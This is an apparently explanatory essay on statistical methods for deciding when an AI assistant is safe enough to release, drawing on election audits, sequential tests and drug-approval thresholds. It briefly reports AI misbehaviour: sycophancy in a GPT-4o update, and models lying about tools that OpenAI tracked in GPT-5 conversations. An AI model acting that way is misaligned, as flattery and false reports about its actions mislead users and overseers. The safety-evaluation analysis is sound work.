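Suppose the developer of an AI agent is 90% sure that its design makes a particular harm, such as deleting a customer's backups, practically impossible. If the developer is wrong, the harm could occur at any rate. The most dangerous rate is one low enough to have caused no harm so far but high enough to cause harm in the next stage. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one harm in the next stage is no more than 2.6% if that stage involves as much use as there has been so far, 4.9% if it involves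 three times as much and 7.3% if it involves ten times as much. A developer who wants at least a 95% chance of a harm-free stage could therefore make each stage three times as large as all the use before it.

The first stage has no track record, and the chance of harm in that stage could be as high as 10%. The stage therefore has to be small, so that a faulty design affects few customers.

Bootstrapping also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same or get no worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), assessors who want to carry a car's clean record from autumn and winter over to spring and summer must say how confident they are that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar work on software changes, which assumes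 that the new version is an improvement. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have violated that assumption, because it was more sycophantic than the version it replaced.

### Extrapolating from the queries closest to failure

Testers normally record a session without failures as clean, however close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring the probability that it produces a harmful answer. They either sample the model's answer many times or calculate the probability directly from the model. Even a query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 has a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer.

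Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues rely on a pattern in which each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the top probability by about the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The logarithm (to base 10) has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

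They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their misuse settings, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead to an unsafe system being cleared.

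The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. For the assistant, a thousand times 30,000 sessions is 30 million, or three days of full use. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at larger multiples, but haven't checked.

The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. The paper acknowledges that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it. It suggests drawing test queries from past use or a small trial, and updating the forecast during deployment. The method forecasts harmful answers, so a developer still needs another way to estimate harms that build up over months of conversation.

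### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than harms, so a developer can measure their rate sooner. *CUBICS* (2026) lists them among the kinds of evidence that assessors can turn into confidence in a safety claim. If one near miss in 100 leads to serious harm, a harm rate of 1 in a million corresponds to a near-miss rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer could rule out that harm rate with 30,000 sessions free of near misses, instead of 3 million free of harm. But if one near miss in 10 leads to harm, the same 30,000 sessions only rule out a harm rate above 1 in 100,000.

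Such a ratio can differ a lot from one kind of driver to another. Human drivers have about eight airbag crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 80 airbag crashes would have come with about ten serious crashes, but there were three. The borrowed ratio overestimated the harm here, and for another system it could as easily underestimate it. To know the right ratio, a developer needs to have seen some harms from the system itself or from one very like it.

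Developers also need to define a near miss in advance and count every one. After an accident, investigators search the records for warnings and usually find some. If nobody searches as hard in the records of systems that had no accident, near misses will seem to predict harm better than they do.

### A budget for harm

A developer can also accept that it will remain uncertain and limit the damage done while it gathers evidence. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that does this for ordinary software updates. Before the release, the team sets the maximum total loss it will accept and the maximum chance of exceeding it. The loss is how much worse users fare with the new version than they would have with the old one.

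The algorithm divides the permitted chance between the stages. With a limit of 1% and ten stages, each gets about 0.1%. After each stage, it estimates the update's effect and the remaining budget, then solves a quadratic equation for the largest next group that stays within that stage's limit. The group never exceeds half of the users, where the comparison with the old version is most precise.

In simulations that capped the chance of exceeding the budget at 5%, the algorithm exceeded it about 1.2% of the time. When an update started out harmful and improved as engineers worked on it, saving part of the budget for later stages led to a faster release. Li and colleagues also applied the algorithm to summary data from a six-stage release at LinkedIn. The data scientists there had not set a budget, but their schedule was close to the one the algorithm would have chosen if it had saved part of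 its budget for later stages.

Rare harms need a different calculation. If neither version has yet caused a serious harm, the estimated effect and its estimated variation are both zero, and the formula allows the largest possible stage. The makers of the assistant could instead use the bound from the rule of three. Suppose they set a budget of five serious harms after 30,000 clean sessions. Even if the true rate is as high as the bound, 1 in 10,000, a next stage of about 26,000 sessions has only a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. If that stage is also clean, the bound falls, and the following stage can have about 49,000 sessions.

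In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the update did more damage at each stage than at the one before. The original algorithm failed there because it based its estimates on past stages and so kept underestimating the next stage's loss. An AI system could also do more harm at each stage if people misusing it learn to defeat its safeguards as its use grows.

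## Can the order of arrival be corrected for?

A sequential test accounts for repeated checking, but it still assumes that the sessions seen so far are representative of those to come. If they aren't, a developer can reweight the early results to match later use, predict results for the missing groups from earlier models, or check whether its conclusion would still hold if every unseen session had the worst possible outcome. It can also randomly select which sessions to examine, so that their order no longer matters.

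### Reweighting the early sessions

Suppose people use the invented assistant in two ways. Routine use, such as drafting letters, causes 1 serious harm per 100,000 sessions. Long companion use, in which people talk to the assistant for months as they would to a friend, causes 40 per 100,000. The tolerance of 1 in 10,000 equals 10 per 100,000.

| Type of use | Harms per 100,000 sessions | Share of early sessions | Share after general release |
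|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 95% | 70% |
| Long companion use | 40 | 5% | 30% |
| Overall harms per 100,000 | | 2.95 | 12.7 |

The early rate, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40, is well within the tolerance, but the later one is above it.

Reweighting means measuring the harm rate in each stratum and multiplying it by that stratum's expected later share. The makers need to know which stratum each session belongs to, what the later shares will be, and how often each kind of use causes harm. The early data contain very little information about companion sessions, the stratum that matters most to the result. A trial of 30,000 sessions includes only 1,500 of them, and together these have a 55% chance of causing no harm. The whole trial has a 41% chance of passing without harm, and makers who applied the rule of three to the total would then clear the assistant.

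Reweighting would stop them. In the worst case consistent with a clean trial, all the risk is in companion use, where the upper bound is 3 in 1,500, or 200 per 100,000. If companion use has a 30% share, the overall bound is 60 per 100,000, six times the tolerance. Lowering it to 10 would take 9,000 clean companion sessions, which means 180,000 early sessions in total. This assistant has only about a 0.5% chance of completing those without harm.

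*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each group by its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Companion sessions have a weight of 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, and the trial has to be six times as long. If 30% of the trial sessions were companion use, every weight would be 1 and 30,000 clean sessions would be enough. Hait therefore recommends settling the target mix first and, if possible, sampling in those proportions. The makers could invite more companion users into the trial, but a short trial would still miss harms that take months to develop.

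Makers have to forecast the later shares. This assistant exceeds its tolerance once companion use passes 23% of sessions, so makers who forecast 20% would clear it by mistake if the actual share rose above 23%. They can allow for this uncertainty by choosing a range, say 10% to 30%, and testing the overall rate at both ends. The rate changes linearly with the share, so an assistant that passes at both ends also passes everywhere in between. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, because the assistant has to pass both.

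Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the early data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that the usual guarantees for reweighting become vacuous when the original data don't cover the later population. Reweighting can also fail when strata are so broad that early and late members of the same stratum differ. In Arizona in 2020, early mail ballots were a poor guide to late ones from the same county. Similarly, the first people to treat an assistant as a companion may differ from those who do so a year later.

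### One test for everyone or one for each stratum

A developer that samples in the target proportions can pool all the sessions in one anytime-valid test, or keep a separate confidence sequence for each stratum and combine them. Hait compared the two designs using two language models' recorded answers to questions in 57 academic subjects, and counted how many questions each design needed to establish which model was better overall.

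The pooled test needed a median of 305 questions. With a separate sequence for every subject, the best designs needed about 24,000 to 30,000, depending on how much each subject counted. Separate sequences need more questions because the permitted 5% error has to cover all 57 subjects, and because the subjects' uncertainties add up instead of partly cancelling. Hait warns that this stratified design is deliberately conservative and that sharper designs exist, but the comparison did not include them. The gap would also be smaller with fewer strata.

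The separate sequences provide a valid result for each subject, and they let the analyst change the weights afterwards. Between the two extremes, Hait tested whether the leading model was better under three different mixes of subjects at once. This took a median of 285 questions, compared with 185 to 205 for one mix, when one-sided tests checked the results more often. (The sampling plan for the three mixes used knowledge of the full data, which a real evaluator would lack.)

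For an AI assistant, a few broad strata are probably worth the extra sessions they require. The makers don't know the future mix of uses, and an acceptable average can hide a group at serious risk. Companion users face four times the tolerated rate whether they account for 5% of sessions or 30%. If the makers applied the tolerance to each stratum separately, they would need 30,000 clean sessions in each, but they could clear routine use while holding back features designed for companionship.

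### Predicting from earlier models

Election desks use past results and the shift in counties that have reported to estimate the vote in counties that have not. A developer can make a similar estimate using an earlier model that has already been in general use. If the new model causes half as many harms as the earlier one in routine use, the developer might assume that it also causes half as many in companion use.

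Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a more direct method, developed at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each, and have the new model write the next response. The rate of bad responses forecasts the rate after release. Using real conversations reduces three problems that, the researchers argue, make most safety evaluations predict this rate poorly: they cover too few situations, are unrepresentative, and are easy to recognise as tests.

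OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from its GPT-5 series and tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour, such as lying about tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, the simulation predicted trends in errors correctly 92% of the time. AlgeriaTech News reports 54% for standard benchmarks, barely better than chance. But clearance depends on the level of harm as well as its direction. A harm rate that falls from 30 to 15 per 100,000 is still above the assistant's tolerance.

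The forecast fails when a new model changes the ratio of harm rates between groups. Suppose the predecessor caused 2 harms per 100,000 routine sessions and 30 per 100,000 companion sessions. The new assistant causes only 1 in routine use, so its makers expect 15 in companion use and an overall rate of 5.2 after general release. But the assistant also remembers earlier conversations, people grow more attached to it, and the true companion rate is 40. The overall rate is then 12.7. The trial is unlikely to expose the mistake, because its 1,500 companion sessions would produce on average 0.2 harms at the predicted rate and 0.6 at the true one.

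Changes like this are more likely when a model gains an ability that its predecessors lacked. For instance, old conversations contain no examples of what people will ask an agent to do once it can spend money. Replacing a single response also can't show how the person would have replied, or what the relationship would be like months later. The simulation can still reveal some new behaviour. AlgeriaTech News reports that it exposed a kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 that traditional tests had missed.

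Developers can measure the method's typical error by replaying past releases, as election desks replay past elections. But developers have few past releases to use, and a method that worked within one series of similar models may do worse on a model trained differently.

### Assuming the worst

The most cautious approach makes no prediction about the outstanding evidence. It assumes that every session with an unknown outcome ended in serious harm:

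highest possible harm rate = (known harms + sessions with unknown outcomes) / all sessions

In an election with a million voters, a candidate who leads by 40,000 votes will win even if every uncounted ballot goes to the runner-up, as long as fewer than 40,000 ballots (4% of the total) remain.

When the harm is rare, far fewer outcomes can be missing. At the assistant's tolerance, a million sessions can include at most 100 serious harms. If the makers know of 30, their conclusion holds only if they are missing the outcomes of at most 70 sessions, or 0.007% of the total. If they are missing 1%, the highest possible rate is about 1 in 100, a hundred times the tolerance. A developer that learns about harm from complaints doesn't know the outcome of most sessions, so it can learn almost nothing from the bound.

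*Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) applies worst-case reasoning to ballots that auditors can't find. If the audit selects a missing ballot, the auditors treat it in the way least favourable to the reported winner. This works when few ballots are missing and the margin is wide. It also requires an upper limit on the number of ballots, since otherwise enough could be missing to change the result, and there is no such limit on the number of future sessions with an AI system.

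The calculation is more useful in reverse, like the AP's calculation of the share a trailing candidate needs. If routine use causes 1 harm per 100,000 sessions and will make up 70% of the total, the assistant stays within its tolerance of 10 per 100,000 as long as the rate in the unseen 30% is below (10 − 0.7) / 0.3, or 31 per 100,000. The makers must decide whether the rate could plausibly be that high. If the previous model caused 30 harms per 100,000 sessions in companion use, they have almost no margin for error.

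### How election auditors use random order

After an election, auditors can choose ballots in an order that has nothing to do with when or where officials counted them. A risk-limiting audit checks the reported winner against a random sample of paper ballots, and it has a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a simple version with a risk limit of 10%:

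1. Officials secure the paper ballots and list how many are in each box, so that auditors can draw any ballot at random.
2. The auditors take as their null hypothesis that the reported winner did not win. They start a running score, T, at 1.
3. They draw a ballot at random. If the reported winner had 60% of the vote, they multiply T by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. These factors come from a share of 59%, which allows a small margin for error in the reported figure.
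4. If T rises above 9.9, they stop and confirm the result.
5. If T falls below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. Otherwise they draw another ballot.

This is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, so the auditors can check T after every ballot without raising the risk. Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would be enough to stop, since 1.18 to the power of 14 is 10.15.

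Such an audit takes about 120 ballots on average if the winner really has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. The number hardly depends on the size of the electorate. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that an audit could have confirmed Barack Obama's 61.1% there with about 97. In Trussler's simulated state, by contrast, the first 7,773 votes to arrive were 30 points off.

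BRAVO, the most widely tried method of this kind, also uses Wald's test. Its successors handle more kinds of election. Stark's SHANGRLA reduces each contest to one or more questions about whether an average is above one half. A ballot scores 1 for the reported winner, 0 for a given loser and one half if it favours neither, so the winner beat that loser if the average score is above one half. If there are several losers, the auditors test each pairing and stop only when they have rejected the null hypothesis for every one. They need no correction for multiple tests, because a wrong result would be confirmed only if it passed all of them.

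BRAVO can't use the stratified samples that some laws require. *ALPHA* (2022) removes this limit and adjusts the test as the audit proceeds, based on the ballots already inspected. SHANGRLA also allows strata, for example when counties use different voting machines. It confirms the reported winner only if the samples rule out every division of errors among the strata that would make that winner wrong. The calculation for the assistant used the same logic when it assigned all the remaining risk to companion use.

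The order of arrival can matter again if the sample is handled carelessly. Auditors may save effort by sorting the selected ballots by precinct before inspecting them, but Lindeman and Stark warn that they must then finish the whole batch before deciding whether to stop. Otherwise the precincts inspected first have too much influence.

### Random review of real sessions

A developer could similarly have experts read randomly chosen sessions and judge whether each one involved serious harm. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that would suit this well. Each ballot enters the sample independently with the same probability, such as 1%, so poll workers can begin sampling on election night without knowing how many ballots there will be. A developer could use the same method to select sessions as they happen, even though a deployment has no final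 session.

Selecting sessions at random removes the bias caused by who complains and whose reports arrive first, but ruling out a rare harm still requires a large sample. An election audit can finish after a hundred ballots because it has to rule out an error of several percentage points. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the experts would have to read 30,000 harmless sessions. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person.

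An automatic classifier can direct the experts to suspicious sessions, but they must still read many of the others. If the classifier marks 99% of sessions as harmless, the experts must read almost 30,000 of those to confirm that it isn't missing harms at the tolerated rate.

The amount of evidence a review needs also depends on whether it samples records singly or in groups. Georgia's 2022 audit sampled batches and tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculates that sampling single cards would have required about 1,300. Cards from one batch tend to resemble each other, as do sessions from one user, so there is reason to read one session from each of many people. However, an expert looking for dependency has to read months of one person's conversations.

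Privacy limits who can do this work. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share real conversations with outside researchers, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. OpenAI has looked at WildChat, a public dataset of conversations, as a substitute, but it over-represents heavy users.

Even the developer may not have a random sample of its users. OpenAI's simulation used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Suppose half of the assistant's companion users refuse permission, but only a tenth of routine users do. Companion use would make up 30% of all sessions but only 19% of those available for review. The harm rate would appear to be 8.5 per 100,000 instead of 12.7, so the assistant would seem to be within its tolerance. The developer could reweight the sample if it could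 still count the sessions of each type without reading them.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch a fraction c of real harms and wrongly flag a fraction w of harmless sessions, then for a rare harm

true rate ≈ (flagged rate − w) / c

Suppose the developer's reviewers flag 25 sessions in 100,000 and catch 60% of harms. If 20 of those flags are false, the true rate of harm is about 8 per 100,000, but if only 15 are false, it is about 17. A second reviewer can recheck the 25 flagged sessions in an afternoon. Missed harms are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 99,975 sessions, but the developer can estimate how many its reviewers miss by mixing in transcripts already known to be harmful. At a catch rate of 60%, the experts need 50,000 apparently clean sessions, instead of the 30,000 they would need if reviewers caught every harm.

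A reviewer can see some harms that the user cannot. OpenAI had AI judges examine conversations in which the user's mood seemed to worsen, and found that these conversations were about twice as likely to break the company's rules for model behaviour. In some of them, the user appeared unable to notice the problem, so waiting for complaints would have missed it.

Other harms never appear in the transcript. A person may follow bad medical advice and fall ill a week later, or an agent's code may fail after the session ends. Lindeman and Stark say that an audit of ballots that officials haven't kept secure "might be mere theater", because even a perfect sample from an unreliable record proves nothing about the election. A developer could contact a random sample of users to find out what happened afterwards, but it would have to account for those who don't answer, as pollsters do.

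When a sample can't settle an election, a full hand count can. AI developers have no equivalent, since they can't examine sessions that haven't happened. If the reviews don't provide enough evidence, developers can only sample more or hold back the next stage.

### When use keeps changing

A random sample of this month's sessions is representative of this month, but not necessarily of later months. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for those later months. It compares the model's error rate in use with its rate on the original test data, and raises an alarm once the difference is demonstrably larger than a margin set in advance. The test uses a confidence sequence for the rate in use, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit even if the data keep drifting.

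The test raises an alarm only for changes that do damage. In one experiment, a program trained to read handwritten digits received images that were blurred, shifted sideways or crossed by a zigzag line. Only the shifted images consistently caused significantly more errors, although they arguably look the least altered to the human eye. An alarm for any change in the data would have gone off needlessly for the other two kinds.

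Here the null hypothesis is that the model is still performing acceptably, so failing to reject it doesn't show that the model is safe. The test also requires the correct answers eventually, which for an assistant come from expert review or reliable reports of harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the number of correct answers needed by combining a few with a model's predictions for the rest.

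When the data drift, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent increase. If the assistant runs for a million sessions at 2.95 harms per 100,000 and the rate then jumps to 12.7, the average takes another 2.6 million sessions to reach the tolerance of 10, during which about 330 more people come to serious harm.

A developer can solve this problem by starting a new test every day, each using only the data from that day onwards. But if it runs such tests forever, it will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the average wait for one is at least 1,000 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that smaller increases in risk take longer to detect on average. A rise from 3 to 13 per 100,000 is large in proportion but tiny in absolute terms, so it would take many sessions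 to detect.

The model may also change while the test is running. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital whose assistant learns from local records every week. At most 5% of the answers it releases may fail an automatic check of dosages, drug conflicts and citations. Their method withholds answers when the model's confidence is too low. It runs an e-process for each confidence threshold and uses the most permissive threshold that the evidence supports. It was the only one of the ten methods they compared that stayed within the error limit and continued to release answers in every experiment. The method guarantees the limit only if the updates do not change the model too abruptly, and the guarantee covers only errors that the automatic check can recognise.

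## How sure must one be, and who has to prove what?

A developer can use good sampling to estimate how likely an AI system is to be unsafe, but not to decide how low that probability must be before clearance. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, given the evidence so far. Let L be the loss from clearing an unsafe system and W the cost of holding back a safe one while more evidence comes in. Clearing the system has an expected loss of p × L. Waiting costs W only if the system is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. The developer should clear the system if

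p × L < (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p < W / (W + L)

Suppose the invented assistant's tolerance of 1 serious harm in 10,000 sessions is the rate at which harms exactly cancel benefits. A good assistant causes harm at a tenth of that rate, so it keeps nine tenths of its benefit. A bad one that causes harm in 1 in 1,000 sessions does ten times as much harm as good, for a net loss of nine times the benefit. If the good assistant's net benefit is 100 million dollars a month, the bad one costs a billion dollars a month.

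Suppose one more month of testing would show whether the assistant is bad. If the developer hosts the assistant and would need a month to notice the fault and roll it back, L is 1 billion dollars and W is 100 million. The developer should clear the assistant now only if the probability that it is bad is below 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%.

If the developer instead publishes the weights and people use the copies for two years, L is 24 billion and the threshold falls to 0.41%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that websites can take down a published model, which stops many casual misusers, but nobody can recall the copies already saved. Users can also remove the safeguards and ignore corrected versions, so the loss could be larger still.

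If good and bad assistants seemed equally likely beforehand, the hosted release needs evidence that favours "good" by 10 to 1, or about 2,300 sessions without serious harm. Publishing the weights needs 240 to 1, or about 5,500 such sessions. The loss is 24 times as large, but the developer needs only 2.4 times as many sessions, because each clean session multiplies the odds. (Ruling out a rate just above the tolerance takes far longer, but clearing such an assistant by mistake also does much less damage.)

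If there is even a 1% chance that the trial is misleading and the assistant is bad anyway, no number of clean sessions can bring the probability below 0.41%. That doubt is hard to remove when a model's weights are published, because people can modify the model in ways no trial tested.

The threshold for a hosted release also depends on how fast the developer can roll it back. If a rollback took three days, the loss would be only 100 million dollars, and under the formula an assistant could be cleared despite an almost even chance that it was bad. Many people would find that unacceptable, partly because adding up dollars leaves out who gains and who loses, and those who benefit are often not those who suffer serious harm.

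*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) raises another objection to thresholds of this kind, arguing that the harm from an error can be too hard to estimate and can differ between decision-makers. A method for doctors partly avoids the problem. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) start from the probability and calculate how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify treatment. In their example, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and Nixon and colleagues judge that it would not be.

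A developer that puts the chance of an unsafe system at 5% can ask whether clearing an unsafe system would be more than 19 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Any fixed threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody has stated it. NBC's 99.5% threshold for calling elections makes sense if a wrong call is about 199 times as bad as delaying a correct one.

Drug regulators usually accept the same 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, even for very different diseases. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which rate would minimise the expected harm to patients. The rate was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose by trying a drug that may not work, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) also say that a trial should be larger when its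 result will affect more people. By that reasoning, an AI assistant for hundreds of millions of users needs a larger trial than a tool for a few thousand specialists.

However, p differs from an error rate because it also depends on how often the systems a developer tests are safe. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (2023) considers trials with a 5% false-positive rate that detect 80% of effective treatments. If one treatment in five works, 20% of the positive results are false, and if one in ten works, 36% are.

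### What waiting can teach

Waiting is worth much less if further testing would reveal nothing and only release can show whether the assistant is bad. The developer must then either release the assistant or abandon it. Suppose a good assistant would bring 2.4 billion dollars in benefits over two years of use. A bad one would still cost 1 billion dollars before its rollback if it were hosted, and 24 billion if its weights were published. The table shows the highest probability of a bad assistant at which releasing it immediately is better than abandoning it.

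| What would settle the question | Hosted assistant | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| One more month of testing | 9.1% | 0.41% |
| Only release | 71% | 9.1% |

The 71% does not justify a full release, because the developer can start with a small stage. A month with 1% of users would do about 1% of the damage. If that were enough to expose a bad assistant, the small stage would serve as a test, and going straight to full release would be better only when the probability of a bad assistant was below 9.1%.

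Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI because they made different assumptions about where evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence comes with time, regardless of how many people use the technology. Each month without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, so society should adopt slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly confident that the technology is safe. If the potential damage is large, they find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and a short delay sacrifices little relative to the long-run benefits.

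Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm becomes visible only through use. His model has two periods, and a larger release in the first is more likely to reveal harm before the second. If adoption is reversible, a full release is worthwhile when the probability of harm is at most

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight given to the second period. (The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) For the assistant, b is 1, d is 11 and δ is about 1, which gives 16.7%, compared with 9.1% if the first period taught nothing. If adoption is irreversible, an immediate full release is best only up to b / ((1 + δ)d − δb), or 4.8%.

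The right assumption depends on the harm. Experts can test whether a model helps people build weapons before releasing it, but they cannot observe dependence that grows over months unless people are using the model. Waiting also helps when reports of past harms have not yet arrived. In the earlier example with exponential delays, a developer knew of only 15% of harms after two weeks. If it paused the trial for another 30 days, it would know of about 57%, without exposing anyone to new sessions.

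A trial is useful only if its result could change the decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes this point about pilot projects, arguing that they are valuable because a company can learn from them and still stop. A developer that will launch on the announced date whatever the trial shows does not get this benefit.

### Presumed unsafe or presumed safe

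After 50 uneventful sessions, whether the assistant is released depends entirely on which claim the evidence has to disprove. This can still be true after 50,000 sessions, in which an assistant whose rate of serious harm is exactly at the tolerated limit would cause five serious harms on average. The table shows the outcome if each claim is presumed true until the data reject it at the 5% level.

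| Serious harms in 50,000 sessions | Presumed unsafe | Presumed safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Cleared | Cleared |
| 2 to 9 | Held back | Cleared |
| 10 or more | Held back | Held back |

Four harms, for example, would be consistent with a harm rate well below the tolerance and with one nearly twice the tolerance. Whether the public gets the assistant would then depend only on whether it is presumed safe or unsafe.

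Either presumption can lead to the wrong decision. Presuming an assistant unsafe would hold back one with half the tolerated harm rate 71% of the time, while presuming it safe would clear one with twice the tolerated rate 46% of the time. More data narrow the range of observed rates over which the two rules lead to different decisions. With 500,000 sessions, that range would be about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000.

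*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers should have to prove safety. It cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests. He argued that the burden of proof should shift to the party threatening damage when the damage may be irreversible and that party has most of the information. AI developers likewise know far more than outsiders about their models. If outsiders had to prove harm, a developer could benefit from not looking for it.

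*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments set the acceptable levels of risk and that developers use a safety case to show that their systems stay within those levels. Governments would need enough expertise of their own to check the developers' arguments.

The main argument for the opposite presumption is that withholding a useful system harms people who would have received better medical advice or finished their work sooner, though nobody can identify them afterwards. Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage innovation. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Developers may also be unable to supply the proof demanded. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances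 that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. If regulators demanded such assurances, presuming that a system is unsafe would amount to banning it.

Governments face the same choice when they write the rules. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A United Nations scientific panel repeated the warning in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

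One way to ease the dilemma is to begin with rules that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) proposes 15 such objectives, including risk assessments and staged deployment. Some object that these would burden developers, but according to the paper, the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones. Others fear that the information could lead to stricter regulation. The paper's response is that people would still have to decide on any new rules, and would need evidence to do so.

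The burden of proof can vary between releases. In the assistant example, the stakes favour a light burden for a small hosted stage, provided the developer collects evidence and can stop quickly, and a heavy one for publishing the weights.

### Many releases, one error budget

A developer that updates its assistant every month makes 12 clearance decisions a year. If every version is exactly at its tolerance and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If only three of the 12 versions are at the tolerance and the rest are safe, the chance is 14%.

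*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for controlling such errors when hypotheses arrive one at a time and nobody knows how many will follow. The simplest method divides an error budget equally among the tests, as in the earlier example with ten versions. If the budget is 5% for a year of 12 releases, each test gets 0.42%, and a version that shows no serious harms needs about 54,800 sessions instead of 30,000.

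If the number of releases is not fixed, the developer can give release number i a share of 5% / (i × (i + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many releases there are.

| Release | Permitted error | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 36,900 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 47,900 |
| 12th | 0.03% | 80,500 |
| 50th | 0.002% | 108,400 |

The developer can still check each version as often as it likes by combining the budget with the betting test. The sceptic's dollar must then grow to 1 divided by the permitted error, which is 40 dollars for the first release and 3,120 for the twelfth. *Online multiple testing with super-uniformity reward* (2021) calls this combination of repeated checks and a stream of new hypotheses "doubly-sequential".

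Requiring three times as much evidence for the fiftieth version as for the first may seem unfair. Another family of methods limits the false discovery rate, here the expected share of clearances that are false. Some of these methods increase the error allowance, or "alpha-wealth", each time a system passes, so later tests need not become ever stricter. However, a developer could build up a large allowance by clearing many trivial updates and then use it when testing a risky one. Limiting the share of errors also offers little protection when a single false clearance could be disastrous.

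Clearance for a hosted system can be provisional. *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"* (2021) describes a procedure that makes an immediate decision on each hypothesis but can revise it until a set deadline. A decision to publish weights can't be revised this way once they are out, so a developer should reserve a much smaller part of its error budget for such decisions.

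Error budgets do not prevent the tolerance for risk from rising gradually. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable compared with what is already available. If each of 12 versions may be 10% more harmful than the last, the final one may be more than three times as harmful as the original. The public is also exposed to every developer's mistakes. If five companies each have an independent 5% chance of a false clearance in a year, the chance of at least one false clearance is 23%.

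### Who should decide

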